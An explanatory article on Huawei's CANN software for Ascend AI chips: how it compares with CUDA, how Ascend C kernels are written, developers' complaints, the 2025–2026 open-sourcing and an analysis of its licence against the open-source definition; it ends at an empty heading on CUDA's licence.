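# Huawei CANN, the software that programs Ascend AI chips, and its release as open source

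## How CANN works and how it differs from CUDA

CANN, short for Compute Architecture for Neural Networks, is the software that programs and runs Ascend chips, the AI processors of the Chinese company Huawei. It connects the chips to frameworks such as PyTorch, in which people write neural networks. Nvidia's counterpart is CUDA, on which much of the world's AI software depends. In August 2025 Huawei announced that it would open most of CANN's source code. Eric Xu, one of its rotating chairmen, repeated the promise a month later in the speech *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect* (2025). How many developers the open code can draw away from Nvidia depends partly on what CANN does and how closely it resembles CUDA.

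An AI chip executes only its own machine instructions. A neural network written in PyTorch is a series of mathematical steps, called operators, such as multiplying two matrices, adding two arrays or applying a function to every element. Each operator needs a program, called a kernel, that carries it out on the chip. Other software has to allocate memory for the data, start the kernels in the right order and pass results among chips when a model is too large for one. On Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs), CUDA does all this. It includes a programming language based on C++, a compiler, a runtime and a large set of libraries. Nvidia has developed them for nearly two decades and supports them only on its own chips.

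That long history makes CUDA expensive to leave. To switch to another maker's chips, a company with its own CUDA kernels must rewrite them, replace the libraries they call and the tools that debug them, and retrain its engineers. This cost of changing supplier is called lock-in, and it grows as more people use CUDA, because programmers learn from code that others have published. *AgenticCANN* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes public CUDA code as abundant and public code in Ascend C, CANN's language for kernels, as extremely scarce. The shortage affects both programmers and AI models that write kernels.

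### The Ascend core

Huawei calls an Ascend chip a neural processing unit (NPU). It does its computing in a few dozen AI Cores. *ENEC* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 910B2, a version of the Ascend 910B, has 24 of these cores, each with one Cube unit and two Vector units. In one execution, the Cube unit multiplies two 16 × 16 matrices of FP16 (two-byte floating-point) numbers, according to Huawei's programmers' guide *Basic Architecture*. This takes 4,096 multiplications, plus the associated additions.

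The Vector units do most of the other arithmetic, such as adding arrays or computing activation functions. They apply one instruction to many numbers at once, a method called SIMD (single instruction, multiple data). A small Scalar unit calculates addresses, handles loops and branches, and sends instructions to the other units. Huawei advises programmers to give it as little arithmetic as possible because it is weak compared with an ordinary processor.

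Before a Cube or Vector unit can compute on data in the chip's main memory, which Huawei calls global memory, the data must move into small buffers next to the unit. A Vector unit uses the Unified Buffer, which holds 192 KB on the 910B and 910C, according to Huawei's *Avoiding Bank Conflicts in the Unified Buffer*. The global memory of a 910B2 holds 64 GB. The Cube unit has separate buffers for its inputs and outputs. On the 910B and 910C, results from a Cube unit must go through global memory to reach a Vector unit, according to Huawei's *NPU Architecture Version 220x*.

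One memory transfer engine brings data in from global memory, and another moves results from the Unified Buffer back to global memory. The Scalar unit puts instructions for each transfer engine, the Cube unit and the Vector unit in separate queues. Instructions within a queue start in order, but the queues run in parallel. An AI Core can therefore fetch one piece of an array while it computes on another, but the program must arrange the work this way and keep the Vector unit from reading data before it arrives.

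### CANN's layers

*Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes CANN as having a driver, a runtime and libraries, as CUDA does, and also a Graph Engine that works on whole networks. Huawei also counts the compiler and the programming language as parts of CANN.

| Part of CANN | What it does | Nearest Nvidia counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Driver | Starts the chip, allocates its resources and schedules commands | Nvidia's GPU driver |
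| Runtime | Lets programs control chips and memory and launch kernels | CUDA runtime |
| Operator libraries | Supply finished kernels for common operators | cuBLAS for matrix arithmetic, cuDNN for neural networks |
| HCCL | Exchanges data among many chips | NCCL |
| Graph Engine | Compiles and optimises a whole network | TensorRT, for running trained models |
| BiSheng compiler | Translates kernels into machine code for the Cube and Vector units | NVCC |
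| Ascend C | Gives programmers a C++-based language for kernels | CUDA C++ |

The Graph Engine matches its Nvidia counterpart least closely. Huawei builds whole-network optimisation into CANN, while Nvidia's users get most of theirs from the frameworks, including PyTorch's own compiler, or from TensorRT, a separate product. BiSheng is also broader than its row suggests, since it accepts kernels written in languages from outside Huawei, such as the Python-based Triton.

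When a PyTorch program runs `c = a + b` on arrays already in an Ascend chip's memory, it reaches CANN through an adapter called torch_npu. If the program runs its operators one at a time, the addition goes to the chip as a separate operation. CANN's operator library supplies the kernel. The runtime manages the memory and puts the kernel in a stream, which keeps operations in order, and the driver passes the command to the chip. The chip's transfer engines bring in the two arrays, its Vector units add them, and the result goes back to global memory. The same steps then repeat for the next operator.

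When the program compiles the network as a graph instead, the Graph Engine has the whole sequence of operators before any of them runs, so it can plan memory for all of them together and fuse neighbouring operators into one kernel. Suppose the next step after the addition is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and each array takes 3 MB. Run separately, the addition moves 9 MB into and out of the cores (two inputs and a result) and ReLU moves another 6 MB. A fused kernel applies ReLU while the sums are still in the Unified Buffer, so it moves 9 MB in total, 40 per cent less, and the runtime launches one kernel instead of two.

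Moving a neural network from Nvidia chips to Ascend can be easy if CANN already supplies the operators it uses. Zuo and colleagues, most of whom work for Huawei, call porting "almost friction-free". But anyone who needs a new operator, or a faster version of an existing one, has to write a kernel. *Ascend to Science* (Xue, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes moving several scientific programs to Ascend chips and concludes that efficient code often has to be restructured around the hardware because a direct translation of the source would run badly.

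### Writing a kernel in Ascend C

An Ascend C kernel for the Vector unit has three stages. CopyIn moves a piece of the input from global memory to the Unified Buffer, Compute does the arithmetic, and CopyOut moves the result back to global memory. Huawei's *Programming Paradigms of Typical Operators* compares this to a production line, where each worker does one task and passes the piece on. The stages are connected by queues. CopyIn puts a piece in a queue when its transfer is complete, and Compute takes it out, waiting if the queue is empty. A resource manager, TPipe, allocates the buffers behind the queues. The queues and TPipe handle most of the synchronisation, so the programmer doesn't have to write it by hand. For matrix multiplication, where data passes through more buffers, Huawei wraps the three stages in ready-made functions.

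With a single buffer per queue, the stages have to take turns. If each stage takes the same time, the Vector unit works only a third of the time, according to Huawei's guide *DoubleBuffer*. Double buffering gives each queue two buffers, so that the Vector unit can compute on one piece of data while the engines load the next and store the last. The programmer sets this with one number in the code, the count of buffers. It takes twice the buffer space. Huawei also warns that double buffering gains little where transfers take up a small share of the time, and nothing where the Vector unit could process all the data at once.

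CUDA programmers usually start by writing the code for one thread, which often computes one element of the result, and then launch thousands or millions of threads. The GPU groups these into warps of 32 threads that execute the same instruction together, a model called SIMT (single instruction, multiple threads). When one warp is waiting for memory, the GPU's scheduler switches to another that is ready, which provides much of the overlap between moving data and computing. An AI Core doesn't have many threads to switch between. Yang and colleagues describe it as a single heavyweight thread, in which the overlap comes from the program's queues.

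CUDA and CANN differ less in highly tuned code. CUDA kernels for Nvidia's matrix units also load tiles, pieces of a larger array, into fast on-chip memory, and Xue and colleagues match each of those steps to one on Ascend. But a CUDA programmer can start with a simple, correct kernel and tune it later, while an Ascend C programmer has to get the tile and buffer sizes right from the start. Qiu and colleagues report that even small errors in these sizes lead to failed compilation or illegal memory access.

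### A worked example

Consider two FP16 arrays, x and y, of 1,572,864 elements each, and a kernel that adds them on a 910B2. In CUDA the core of such a kernel, for an Nvidia chip, would be two lines:

```
int i = blockIdx.x * blockDim.x + threadIdx.x;
if (i < n) z[i] = x[i] + y[i];
```

Each thread works out its position and adds one pair of numbers. With 256 threads per block, the program launches 6,144 blocks, and the GPU assigns each block to a processor as one becomes free.

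On the 910B2, the programmer divides the arrays among 48 Vector units, so each unit gets 32,768 elements. At two bytes per element, a unit's shares of x, y and the result z take 64 KB each and together exactly fill the 192 KB Unified Buffer. The addition could in principle run in one pass, but double buffering would need 384 KB.

So the programmer cuts each share into smaller tiles, a step called tiling. A tile of 8,192 elements takes 16 KB. Three of them take 48 KB, or 96 KB with double buffering, and each unit works through four tiles:

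```
for each of the 4 tiles:
    CopyIn:   load 8,192 elements of x and of y; put them in queues
    Compute:  take x and y from their queues; z = x + y; queue z
    CopyOut:  take z from its queue; store it in global memory
```

Tiles of 16,384 elements would also fit with double buffering, but they would fill all 192 KB. If the three stages took equal time, four tiles would need 12 steps without double buffering and 6 with it.

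The addition kernel spends far more time moving data than computing. It moves about 9.4 million bytes, which takes about 6 microseconds at the memory bandwidth of 1.6 terabytes per second that Xue and colleagues list for the 910B. The arithmetic takes well under one microsecond. Double buffering can overlap the arithmetic with the transfers, but it cannot make the transfers faster. Only fusion with a neighbouring operator would remove some of them. The kernel is so short that even setting up TPipe matters, since this takes hundreds of nanoseconds according to Huawei's *Static Tensor Programming*, which also describes a more manual style that avoids the delay.

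The placement of tiles within the buffer also affects speed. The Unified Buffer has 48 memory banks in 16 groups, and the Vector unit can read or write only one 32-byte row per group in each cycle. Huawei gives the example of adding two arrays, x and y, to produce a third, z, where each array takes 16 KB and there is no double buffering. If y directly follows x, the unit needs rows from the same group at the same time and has to wait. Leaving 256 unused bytes after x and moving z further away avoids these conflicts.

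The example's data also divides evenly into the 32-byte blocks that the Unified Buffer uses. With one more element, one unit would have two bytes left over. Ascend C has a special copy function for such remainders, and *AscendCraft* (Wen, Ge and colleagues, 2026) lists its many arguments among the language's difficulties. In the CUDA version, the test `i < n` already handles this case.

### PTO and the Ascend 950

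Several of these figures apply to only one hardware design. Huawei's *Architecture Changes from 220x to 351x* compares the design of the 910B and 910C with a newer one that has the features Xu announced for the Ascend 950 generation. The newer Unified Buffer has eight groups of two 16 KB banks, or 256 KB in all, which changes both the best tile size and the way to avoid bank conflicts. Huawei added a direct path from the Cube unit's output buffer to the Unified Buffer, so this data no longer has to go through global memory. It also removed some paths, including the direct one from global memory to the Cube unit's input buffers, so kernels that relied on that path now have to copy the data in two steps.

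PTO, short for Parallel Tile Operation, is meant to make such moves easier. It is a virtual instruction set, which means that programmers write in its instructions and software translates them for each chip. Nvidia has long had its own virtual instruction set, PTX, whose instructions describe the work of a single thread. PTO instructions act on whole tiles. For example, one adds two tiles and another loads a tile from memory. Huawei's *PTO Tile Library* (2025) defines more than 90 standard instructions and supports the 910B, the 910C and the 950. It also supports ordinary processors, so programmers can check their results without an Ascend chip.

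The programmer still chooses the size and shape of the tiles and the order of the instructions, so PTO allows tuning but leaves the programmer much of the work. In spring 2026, an automatic mode, in which BiSheng would assign the buffers and insert the synchronisation, worked mainly in simulation on ordinary processors. Huawei timed a PTO kernel for attention, the step in which a language model relates the words of a text to one another, against the version in torch_npu on a 910B2. The PTO kernel was 2.79 times as fast on sequences of 1,024 tokens and 1.12 times as fast on 32,768, so the extra layer did not prevent fast code on this operator. The test covered a single chip, so it provides little evidence about portability.

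Even with PTO, the Vector unit is best suited to applying the same operation to numbers stored in a row, because it uses SIMD, and it handles irregular work poorly. When Yang and colleagues, a team from the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Huawei, moved an established lossless compression method from the GPU to the 910B2, it ran extremely slowly. The hardware could not take a different branch for each element, had no instructions for scattering values to separate addresses, and was slow with pieces of varying length. The team had to design a new algorithm that avoids branches.

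Huawei added SIMT alongside SIMD in the Ascend 950 generation to deal with such cases. Xu says that SIMD processes blocks of vectors in a pipeline, SIMT handles more fragmented data, and the combination makes development easier. The 950 also accesses memory in units of 128 bytes, down from 512, so a program that needs one isolated four-byte number fetches 124 unneeded bytes instead of 508.

A single kernel can use both SIMD and SIMT. In an example from Huawei's *SIMD and SIMT Programming*, SIMT threads copy numbers from scattered positions in global memory into the Unified Buffer, and SIMD instructions then add a constant to all of them. A Vector core runs only one mode at a time, and both use the same arithmetic hardware, so SIMT adds flexibility but no computing power. SIMT also needs at least 32 KB of the 256 KB Unified Buffer as a cache, and the system reserves another 8 KB, which leaves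 at most 216 KB for the kernel's own data.

Much of this will look familiar to a CUDA programmer. The threads come in warps of 32, and names such as `threadIdx` and `blockIdx` are the same. Existing CUDA kernels still need porting, however, and they cannot yet be ported as pure SIMT kernels. According to Huawei's *Introduction* to the SIMT functions, these functions work only in kernels that combine the two modes, and a later version will support pure SIMT kernels.

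## Developers' complaints and Huawei's promise of August 2025

Huawei launched its first two Ascend chips, the 310 and the 910, in 2018 and 2019, and CANN dates from the same period. When Huawei introduced MindSpore, its counterpart to PyTorch, Xu presented CANN as the layer that makes the chips usable, according to the Chinese news site Huanqiu. He promised to open MindSpore's source code in early 2020, but CANN stayed closed. Anton Shilov writes in *Fragmented ecosystems and limited supply*, published by Tom's Hardware, that until 2025 developers received CANN mainly as precompiled packages, which they could run but not inspect.

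On paper, the best version of the early Ascend 910 chip had roughly the computing power of Nvidia's A100, the leading chip of 2020, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. But Chinese developers mostly kept using Nvidia. The first model reportedly trained entirely on Chinese hardware came out only in January 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*.

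US export controls pushed more developers towards Ascend, though they also made Ascend chips harder to produce. In 2020, sanctions barred the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC from making chips for Huawei (Caixin Global, *Huawei's bold AI bet aims to fill Nvidia's void in China*, 2025). Washington later restricted Nvidia's chip sales to China and tightened the limits in October 2023, leaving Chinese buyers with less powerful versions. Many of the developers who then complained about CANN were using it because they could not get enough Nvidia chips.

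### Bugs, thin documentation and visiting engineers

In September 2024 the Financial Times reported that bugs in Huawei's software were holding back China's efforts to replace Nvidia. OODA Loop's *Huawei's bug-ridden software hampers China's efforts to replace Nvidia in AI* reproduces much of the story. An unnamed Huawei researcher said CANN made Ascend "difficult and unstable to use". Random errors were hard to trace because the documentation was poor, and finding the cause took a talented developer who could read the source code. Customers with precompiled packages didn't have the source code that Huawei's own staff could read.

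Another engineer, briefed on how the search company Baidu used Ascend, said the chips crashed frequently. Other insiders told the newspaper that Ascend was popular for inference (running a finished model) but lagged far behind Nvidia in training new ones. They blamed instability and slow connections between chips as well as CANN, so better software would have solved only part of the problem.

The trade publication Capacity Media asked Huawei about the story, but the company declined to comment. Capacity Media's article *Huawei's Nvidia alternative AI chips face speed and stability issues* quotes Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia, who agreed that Ascend was not known for being easy to use. He said this was largely because CANN was young, and that Huawei's own team knew it was behind. He also praised the company's on-site support.

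Customers needed that support. Huawei sent engineers to help them move training code from CUDA to CANN, as DevX also reported. Baidu, Tencent and the speech-recognition company iFlytek were among the customers they helped. McMahon, in *Can Huawei Take On Nvidia's CUDA?*, compares this with Nvidia's early years, when its staff helped scientists rewrite their algorithms for GPUs. But sending engineers is an expensive way to win users, and the fixes they make for one customer aren't written up for others to consult.

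In June 2024 a user of Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site, called CANN's documentation plentiful but disorganised. The user also wrote that a public model could run on Ascend only after Huawei had optimised it, and that this optimisation was slow.

Writers on Ascend often repeat the phrase "a road full of pitfalls". McMahon traces it to a February 2025 Zhihu post by an intern at an unnamed company. The company was short of computing power, so its interns had only the Ascend 910B for training and development. Over six months, the intern rarely found solutions online and needed Huawei's engineers to help solve some problems. The intern wrote the post to spare other Ascend developers the same trouble. It received 426 upvotes, and one commenter guessed that CANN would not be mature and stable until 2027.

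McMahon also compared the two companies' developer forums. Nvidia's had several discussions only days old, while the newest posts on Huawei's CANN pages were from January 2025.

One complaint had a known technical cause. Huawei maintains the torch_npu adapter outside PyTorch's main code, so PyTorch's developers do not automatically test their changes against it, and a new PyTorch version can break something on Ascend without anyone noticing. At a PyTorch meeting in Shanghai in 2024, a Huawei engineer acknowledged that devices supported in this way often have stability problems.

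### DeepSeek's attempt to train on Ascend

The most damaging report concerned DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose R1 model had drawn worldwide attention in January 2025. In mid-August the Financial Times, which had three sources according to insideHPC's *DeepSeek Model Delay Forces Use of NVIDIA GPUs* (2025), reported that Chinese officials had encouraged DeepSeek to switch to Ascend after R1. The newspaper said DeepSeek had persistent technical problems when it tried to train its next model, R2, and went back to Nvidia chips for training while keeping Ascend for inference. DeepSeek could not complete a successful training run even with Huawei engineers on site, and the launch slipped from May, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly delayed its latest AI model after technical issues*.

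Training demands more of a chip and its software than inference does, because many chips must work on one job for a long time and a crash or a slow connection can hold up all of them. In inference, an operator can split users' requests among smaller groups of chips and restart one group without stopping the rest.

Shilov noted that month that DeepSeek had not confirmed the account, so it rested on the Financial Times alone. He also thought that DeepSeek might have started with CANN only that spring, which would have left it little time to port its programs from CUDA. In that case, the failure is better evidence of how hard it is to switch than of what Ascend could do with longer preparation. Ritwik Gupta, an AI researcher at Berkeley, told the newspaper that Huawei was having "growing pains" and would eventually catch up. But he also considered its software inferior to Nvidia's, according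 to SiliconANGLE (2025).

About a week after the story, DeepSeek released V3.1. In *China's DeepSeek quietly releases an open-source rival to GPT-5*, Goldman (2025) described the model as optimised for Chinese chips. DeepSeek said it had trained V3.1 with a number format meant for domestic chips that would soon appear. The format is a type of FP8, which stores each number in eight bits. The Ascend 910C has no native support for FP8, so the release did not rebut the report about R2. Xu announced native FP8 support for the 950 series a month later.

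### What specialists achieved with CloudMatrix384

Meanwhile, specialists had made Ascend chips run a very large model quickly. In June 2025, Zuo and colleagues from Huawei and the Chinese AI company SiliconFlow described how they served DeepSeek-R1 on CloudMatrix384. This system connects 384 Ascend 910C chips and 192 Huawei Kunpeng processors through a fast network that lets any chip exchange data directly with any other.

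The team divided the work among three pools of hardware. The first handles prefill, in which the model reads the user's prompt. The second handles decode, in which the model writes the reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The third stores intermediate results from earlier prompts for reuse. Every chip can reach these results equally fast, so the system can send a request to whichever chip is free.

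R1 has 671 billion parameters, many of them in separate subnetworks called experts, and each token passes through only a few of these. The team spread the experts over 320 chip dies, one per die, so that no die had to run several in turn. This shortens computing time but sends much more data across the network, so the design works only because the network is fast. The team also wrote fused kernels, overlapped the processing of successive small batches, and converted R1's numbers to eight-bit integers.

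With prompts of about 4,000 tokens, each chip processed 6,688 prompt tokens per second in prefill. In decode, it generated 1,943 reply tokens per second while each user waited less than 50 milliseconds for the next token. That limit gives each user at least 20 tokens per second, so one chip could generate up to about 97 replies at once. When the team lowered the limit to 15 milliseconds, output fell to 538 tokens per second, enough for about eight replies.

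Zuo and colleagues also claimed an efficiency advantage over Nvidia, measured in tokens per second for each TFLOPS (a trillion operations per second) of a chip's computing power. CloudMatrix384 reached 4.45 in prefill and 1.29 in decode, above published results for Nvidia's H100 and H800. The Nvidia figures came from other teams' publications rather than a side-by-side test. Nvidia had also moved on to its Blackwell generation by then. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* put one Ascend 910C at a third of a Blackwell chip's performance and explained that Huawei made up for this by using five times as many chips. The extra chips raised power consumption, which Forrester's *Huawei Just Raised The Stakes* puts at 3.9 times that of Nvidia's GB200 system.

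These results are compatible with the complaints, because Huawei's engineers knew the chips, could read CANN's source code and could write new kernels wherever the existing ones were slow, while the intern on Zhihu had to search the internet for error messages. The paper also covers only inference, which DeepSeek reportedly kept its Ascend chips for. McMahon writes that DeepSeek's engineers reportedly put the 910C at up to 60 per cent of an H100's inference performance, with more to gain from tuning CANN. So by mid-2025 Ascend could serve large models well if experts prepared the software, but most of those experts worked for Huawei.

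### The promise of August 5, 2025

DeepSeek's success made the shortage of experts more pressing. Xu said that customers raised many problems and requests concerning Ascend after DeepSeek made its models public. From January to the end of April 2025, Huawei's AI teams worked to make inference on the 910B and 910C keep up with demand. He gave the company's official response at an industry summit in Beijing on August 5 and restated its four conclusions in Shanghai on September 18:

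1. Huawei will make its money in AI from hardware.
2. It will open CANN's source code, except for the compiler and the virtual instruction set, where it will open only the interfaces. The deadline for the version that supports the 910B and 910C is December 31, 2025. Future versions will follow the launch of the products they support.
3. It will fully open its Mind series of application kits and development tools by the same date.
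4. It will fully open its openPangu AI models. Xu gave no date for this.

The first conclusion explains why Huawei could accept the other three. A company that earns its money from chips loses little by giving software away, and gains if better software sells more chips. Nvidia does not charge for CUDA either, but keeping it closed helps Nvidia hold on to a large base of locked-in customers. Huawei had far fewer outside developers to hold on to. Xu's stated reasons were that opening CANN would "speed up innovation from developers" and "make Ascend easier to use", according to Investing.com's *Huawei to open-source AI chip toolkit to challenge Nvidia* (2025), which summarises a South China Morning Post report.

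The exception for the compiler matters to anyone who writes kernels. An interface lets programmers connect their own tools to the compiler and see some of what it does, which helps with tuning, but they would need its source code to change or replace it (The Digital Insider, 2025, *Huawei details open-source AI development roadmap at Huawei Connect 2025*). Under these terms, customers could fix errors in CANN's libraries themselves but would still have to wait for Huawei to fix errors in the compiler.

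### How the press and analysts received it

Much of the coverage left this exception out. The state news agency Xinhua announced a "full open-source release" in China Daily's *Huawei open-sources chip software ecosystem* (2025), and Trivium China's *Huawei open-sources AI chip software platform CANN* (2025) also said that Huawei would open CANN fully. CRN Asia's *Huawei's open-source gambit* even listed the compiler tools among the parts to be fully opened. Shilov wrote in August that Huawei had already released the whole toolchain's source code, though he added that the company had not confirmed what this included. At that point Huawei had promised to release the code by a deadline more than four months away.

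Xinhua contrasted Huawei's openness with Nvidia's closed CUDA and reported that AI companies, universities and research institutes had joined an initiative to develop CANN together. Huawei told the agency that CANN, after seven years of development, could support the entire process of training and deploying a model. The Financial Times published its account of DeepSeek's failed training run a week later.

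The trade press was more sceptical, but its main objection came largely from one article. Aaron Klotz wrote in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei is making its Ascend AI GPU software toolkit open-source* that CANN would probably need years to approach CUDA's maturity. TrendForce's *Huawei Open-Sources CANN Toolkit for Ascend AI GPUs* (2025) cited him on this, and Design & Reuse's *Can Huawei's open-sourced CANN toolkit break the CUDA monopoly?* (2025) said the same in almost identical words. TechRadar's *Brave or foolhardy?*, which also drew on Klotz, said CANN could become the first serious alternative to CUDA in years if a lively community formed around it, but that Huawei would also have to match Nvidia in trust, documentation and compatibility.

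The best argument for the move is that it addressed developers' complaints. With the source code, a programmer who meets an undocumented error can look for the cause without waiting for a visit from Huawei, and can publish the fix for others. Universities and start-ups can tune CANN for uses that Huawei has no time for. Chinese companies also had few other ways to move away from CUDA. According to Klotz, Nvidia's licence has since 2024 forbidden translation layers, which let CUDA programs run on other makers' chips. Export controls also brought customers to Huawei who would have to learn CANN.

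CUDA's history supports the doubters. Nvidia never opened CUDA's source code. McMahon describes how the company made the software free, put it on gaming cards that many people already owned, and spent years helping researchers use it. Developers adopted CUDA because the chips were widespread and the tools worked. Shilov argues that developers follow scale, which Huawei lacked because sanctions limited its production. Epoch AI notes that Huawei reportedly made 200,000 Ascend 910B chips in 2024, while about a million Nvidia GPUs reached China legally.

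Some large Chinese technology companies had further reasons not to buy Huawei's chips. They competed with Huawei in other businesses, expected it to adapt to their platforms, and worried about overheating in the 910C, according to Wccftech's *China's tech titans aren't buying Huawei chips*, which relays reporting by The Information. Releasing CANN as open source could make it easier to repair, but would not fix the overheating or remove the rivalry.

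## What Huawei released, what it kept closed and what the licence allows

On September 20, 2025, two days after Xu's speech, Zhang Dixuan, president of Huawei's Ascend business, gave a timetable for fulfilling the promise. He said Huawei would publish all of CANN's operators on GitCode, a Chinese site for sharing source code, by late September, and the Graph Engine, Ascend C and other core software in December. He also pledged 1,500 PFLOPS of computing power (a PFLOPS is 1,000 TFLOPS) and 30,000 development boards a year for outside developers, according to Huawei's *Ascend* (2025).

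On the same occasion Huawei founded a Technical Steering Committee for CANN, which Zhang linked to global collaboration on technical standards and development plans. By October 2026 CANN also had project management committees, as well as special interest groups through which companies, universities and individual developers could take part, as China Youth Net reported in *CANN开源开放打造AI人才培养和创新黑土地* (2026). An outsider who wants to change the driver, for example, submits code for an automated check. A committer then reviews it, and a maintainer does the final review and merges it.

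### What came out, and when

Huawei met the December deadline for several core parts. It first released CANN's *runtime* (2025) and *driver* (2025) that month, and it opened the PTO library, CANN's *pto-isa* (2025), on December 27. Xu had promised to open only the interfaces of the virtual instruction set. If he meant PTO, Huawei released more than he promised, because the repository also includes working implementations of the instructions.

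The runtime is the most useful of these releases for developers who had complained of random errors. Its source code covers memory management, streams and task scheduling. It also includes diagnostic tools that save an operator's inputs, outputs and tiling data when the operator fails on the chip. A programmer can change this code, compile it and install the result over the runtime in Huawei's package.

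The Graph Engine and Ascend C have separate repositories, called ge and asc-devkit. Huawei listed both as open on February 28, 2026, so they were at most two months late. The operators are harder to date. At a conference in Beijing on May 22, 2026, Huawei counted more than 50 repositories and 800 operators, as the Huanqiu journalist Zhang Yang reported in *鲲鹏昇腾开发者大会2026在京举办* (2026). This confirms that the release was large, but doesn't establish that all the operators came out by late September.

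Xu had also promised to open the code for later chips as they went on sale. He had scheduled the first, the Ascend 950PR, for the first quarter of 2026. Huawei roughly kept to the plan, adding support for the 950 generation to the driver and the PTO library in March and to the runtime in April.

The pledge of 1,500 PFLOPS is small compared with Huawei's sales. Xu put a system of 384 Ascend 910C chips at up to 300 PFLOPS, so five such systems would meet the pledge if Zhang used the same number format. Huawei had already deployed more than 300 of them. Developers did get some free computing power through CANNLab, a cloud service where they can write and test kernels without owning a chip, according to China Youth Net. For Ascend C, the cloud environment offered only 910B-generation hardware, according to CANN's *Quick Start* guide to the language. Neither source gives a total for computing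 power or boards, so it is unclear from them whether Huawei kept this part of its promise.

### The compiler, the driver and the firmware

In a February 28 press release for the MWC trade fair in Barcelona, Huawei (2026) said it had "fully open-sourced" CANN, including operator libraries, acceleration libraries, graph computing and programming languages. Two weeks earlier, after a Huawei media event, GMT8 Press's *The ascend CANN completes open source and open access* (2026) had reported that the open-sourcing was complete.

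The press release did not list the compiler, BiSheng. *HIVM*, an April 15 paper by six Huawei engineers (Tarasov, Trachino and colleagues, 2026), described BiSheng as "not yet open-sourced" and available only as a finished program inside CANN. "Fully" therefore meant everything except the compiler, which Xu had excluded from the start. The word "yet" suggests that Huawei may open BiSheng later.

The engineers' slides follow a kernel written in Triton through each step of compilation. The kernel multiplies two 16 × 16 matrices, scales the result, adds a constant and replaces negative numbers with zero. An adapter called Triton-Ascend translates it for AscendNPU IR, a compiler layer that plans and fuses operations. This layer rewrites the arithmetic as operations on whole arrays and removes redundant steps. BiSheng then turns the result into machine code. Only this last step is closed, so outsiders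 can read and change everything before it, including the way operations are fused.

Open Source For You's *Huawei Open Sources AscendNPU IR And Triton-Ascend* (2026) presented these two layers as newly opened in August, although Tarasov and colleagues had linked to both repositories in April. AscendNPU IR still depends on the closed BiSheng compiler. Running a kernel from start to finish requires the CANN package and a template library, and building that library requires BiSheng, according to Ascend's *Build and Installation*.

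Most of the driver's source code is now public. The repository covers chip management, memory sharing and task scheduling, but according to CANN's *Quick Start* guide to the driver, the build also downloads prebuilt binary libraries. The firmware, which runs on the Ascend hardware, is still closed, and users download it from Huawei's Ascend site.

Because of these dependencies, a developer who fixes a bug in the Ascend C kit can compile the new version only against the matching CANN package and cannot yet upgrade the kit independently. Anyone who downloads that package, the driver or the firmware prebuilt must also accept the separate Huawei Enterprise End User License Agreement, according to Huawei's *Installing the NPU Driver, Firmware, and CANN*. Most developers therefore work under two sets of terms, one for the source code and one for the software they run it with.

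### The licence, clause by clause

Huawei's *CANN Open Software License Agreement Version 2.0* governs the Graph Engine and the PTO library. The driver lists both this licence and version 2 of the GNU General Public License (GPL), which the Linux kernel uses. Huawei was still using version 2.0 of its own licence in July 2026, when *CANN Bench* (2026), a set of tests for compute kernels written by AI, appeared under that licence in the official CANN repository.

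Other Ascend software has more permissive terms. The AscendNPU IR repository and MindSpore both use the Apache License 2.0, which lets anyone use the code on any hardware. MindStudio's *LICENSE Statement* places one of Huawei's development tools under the Mulan Permissive Software License, a Chinese counterpart to Apache 2.0. The permissive licences tend to cover software that has to work with outside projects, while the restrictive one covers the code closest to the chip.

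Clause 1 of the CANN licence defines two terms that the rest of the licence relies on. "Software" includes the CANN interfaces, source code, binaries and documents that Huawei provides under the licence. "Huawei AI Processors" are AI chips sold under Huawei's brands, including Ascend and Kirin, or designed, made or supplied by Huawei.

Clause 2.1 lets anyone download, use, change, integrate and distribute the software worldwide and free of charge, but only to develop software "solely for use in systems with Huawei AI Processors and/or Software". The same limit applies to programs that they build on CANN and distribute. Users cannot transfer or sublicense their rights, and the grant is "revocable".

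Clause 3.1 turns this limit into a prohibition on using CANN in any way to develop or distribute software for systems with processors other than Huawei's AI processors. Read literally, this would cover a server that combines Ascend chips with an Intel processor. Huawei is very unlikely to intend that, because it distributes CANN for such machines itself. The clause could more realistically affect a company that tunes a Triton kernel with CANN and also runs it on Nvidia chips, since the text doesn't clearly exempt this.

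The rest of clause 3 is ordinary. Users must keep the copyright notices and give recipients a copy of the agreement. They may distribute changed versions without publishing the source code. Clause 4 excludes all warranties and liability.

Under clause 5.1, Huawei may end the agreement at any time if the user breaks any term, or if the user directly or indirectly starts a legal proceeding against anyone, alleging that CANN infringes the user's intellectual property. A company that finds its own patented method in CANN would therefore risk its licence by suing Huawei or another CANN user. If Huawei ends the agreement, clause 5.2 requires the company to stop using CANN at once and delete it, along with everything derived from it. The company's rights also become void from the beginning, which could expose its past use to a claim. The agreement gives the user no time to correct a breach. It describes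 the licence as "revocable" but does not make clear whether Huawei may withdraw it on grounds that clause 5.1 does not list.

### Is it open source?

The usual standard for open-source licences is the Open Source Definition, a list of ten criteria kept by the Open Source Initiative (OSI), a US non-profit. The CANN licence meets some of these criteria, since Huawei publishes source code, charges no royalty and lets users distribute changed versions.

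The licence fails the sixth criterion, under which a licence must not restrict the use of a program in a field of endeavour. Writing software for other companies' chips is such a field, and clause 3.1 bars the use of CANN's code in it. Huawei could reply that the clause restricts hardware and leaves every profession and industry free to use CANN, but that freedom would not help a chip designer at a rival company or a researcher who wants to adapt CANN's operators to several makers' chips.

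The OSI's tenth criterion requires a licence to be technology-neutral, meaning that none of its terms may depend on an individual technology. The OSI wrote it mainly to address licences that users must accept by clicking a button, but its wording is general, and the main grant of rights in the CANN licence depends on Huawei's processors. The third criterion requires a licence to allow derived works, but CANN's allows only those meant for Huawei's systems.

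"Source-available" is therefore the more accurate term for the parts of CANN under this licence. Other parts of Ascend's software use the Apache, Mulan and GPL licences, which all meet the OSI's definition of open source, so the software as a whole mixes open-source and source-available code.

### How CUDA's licence compares

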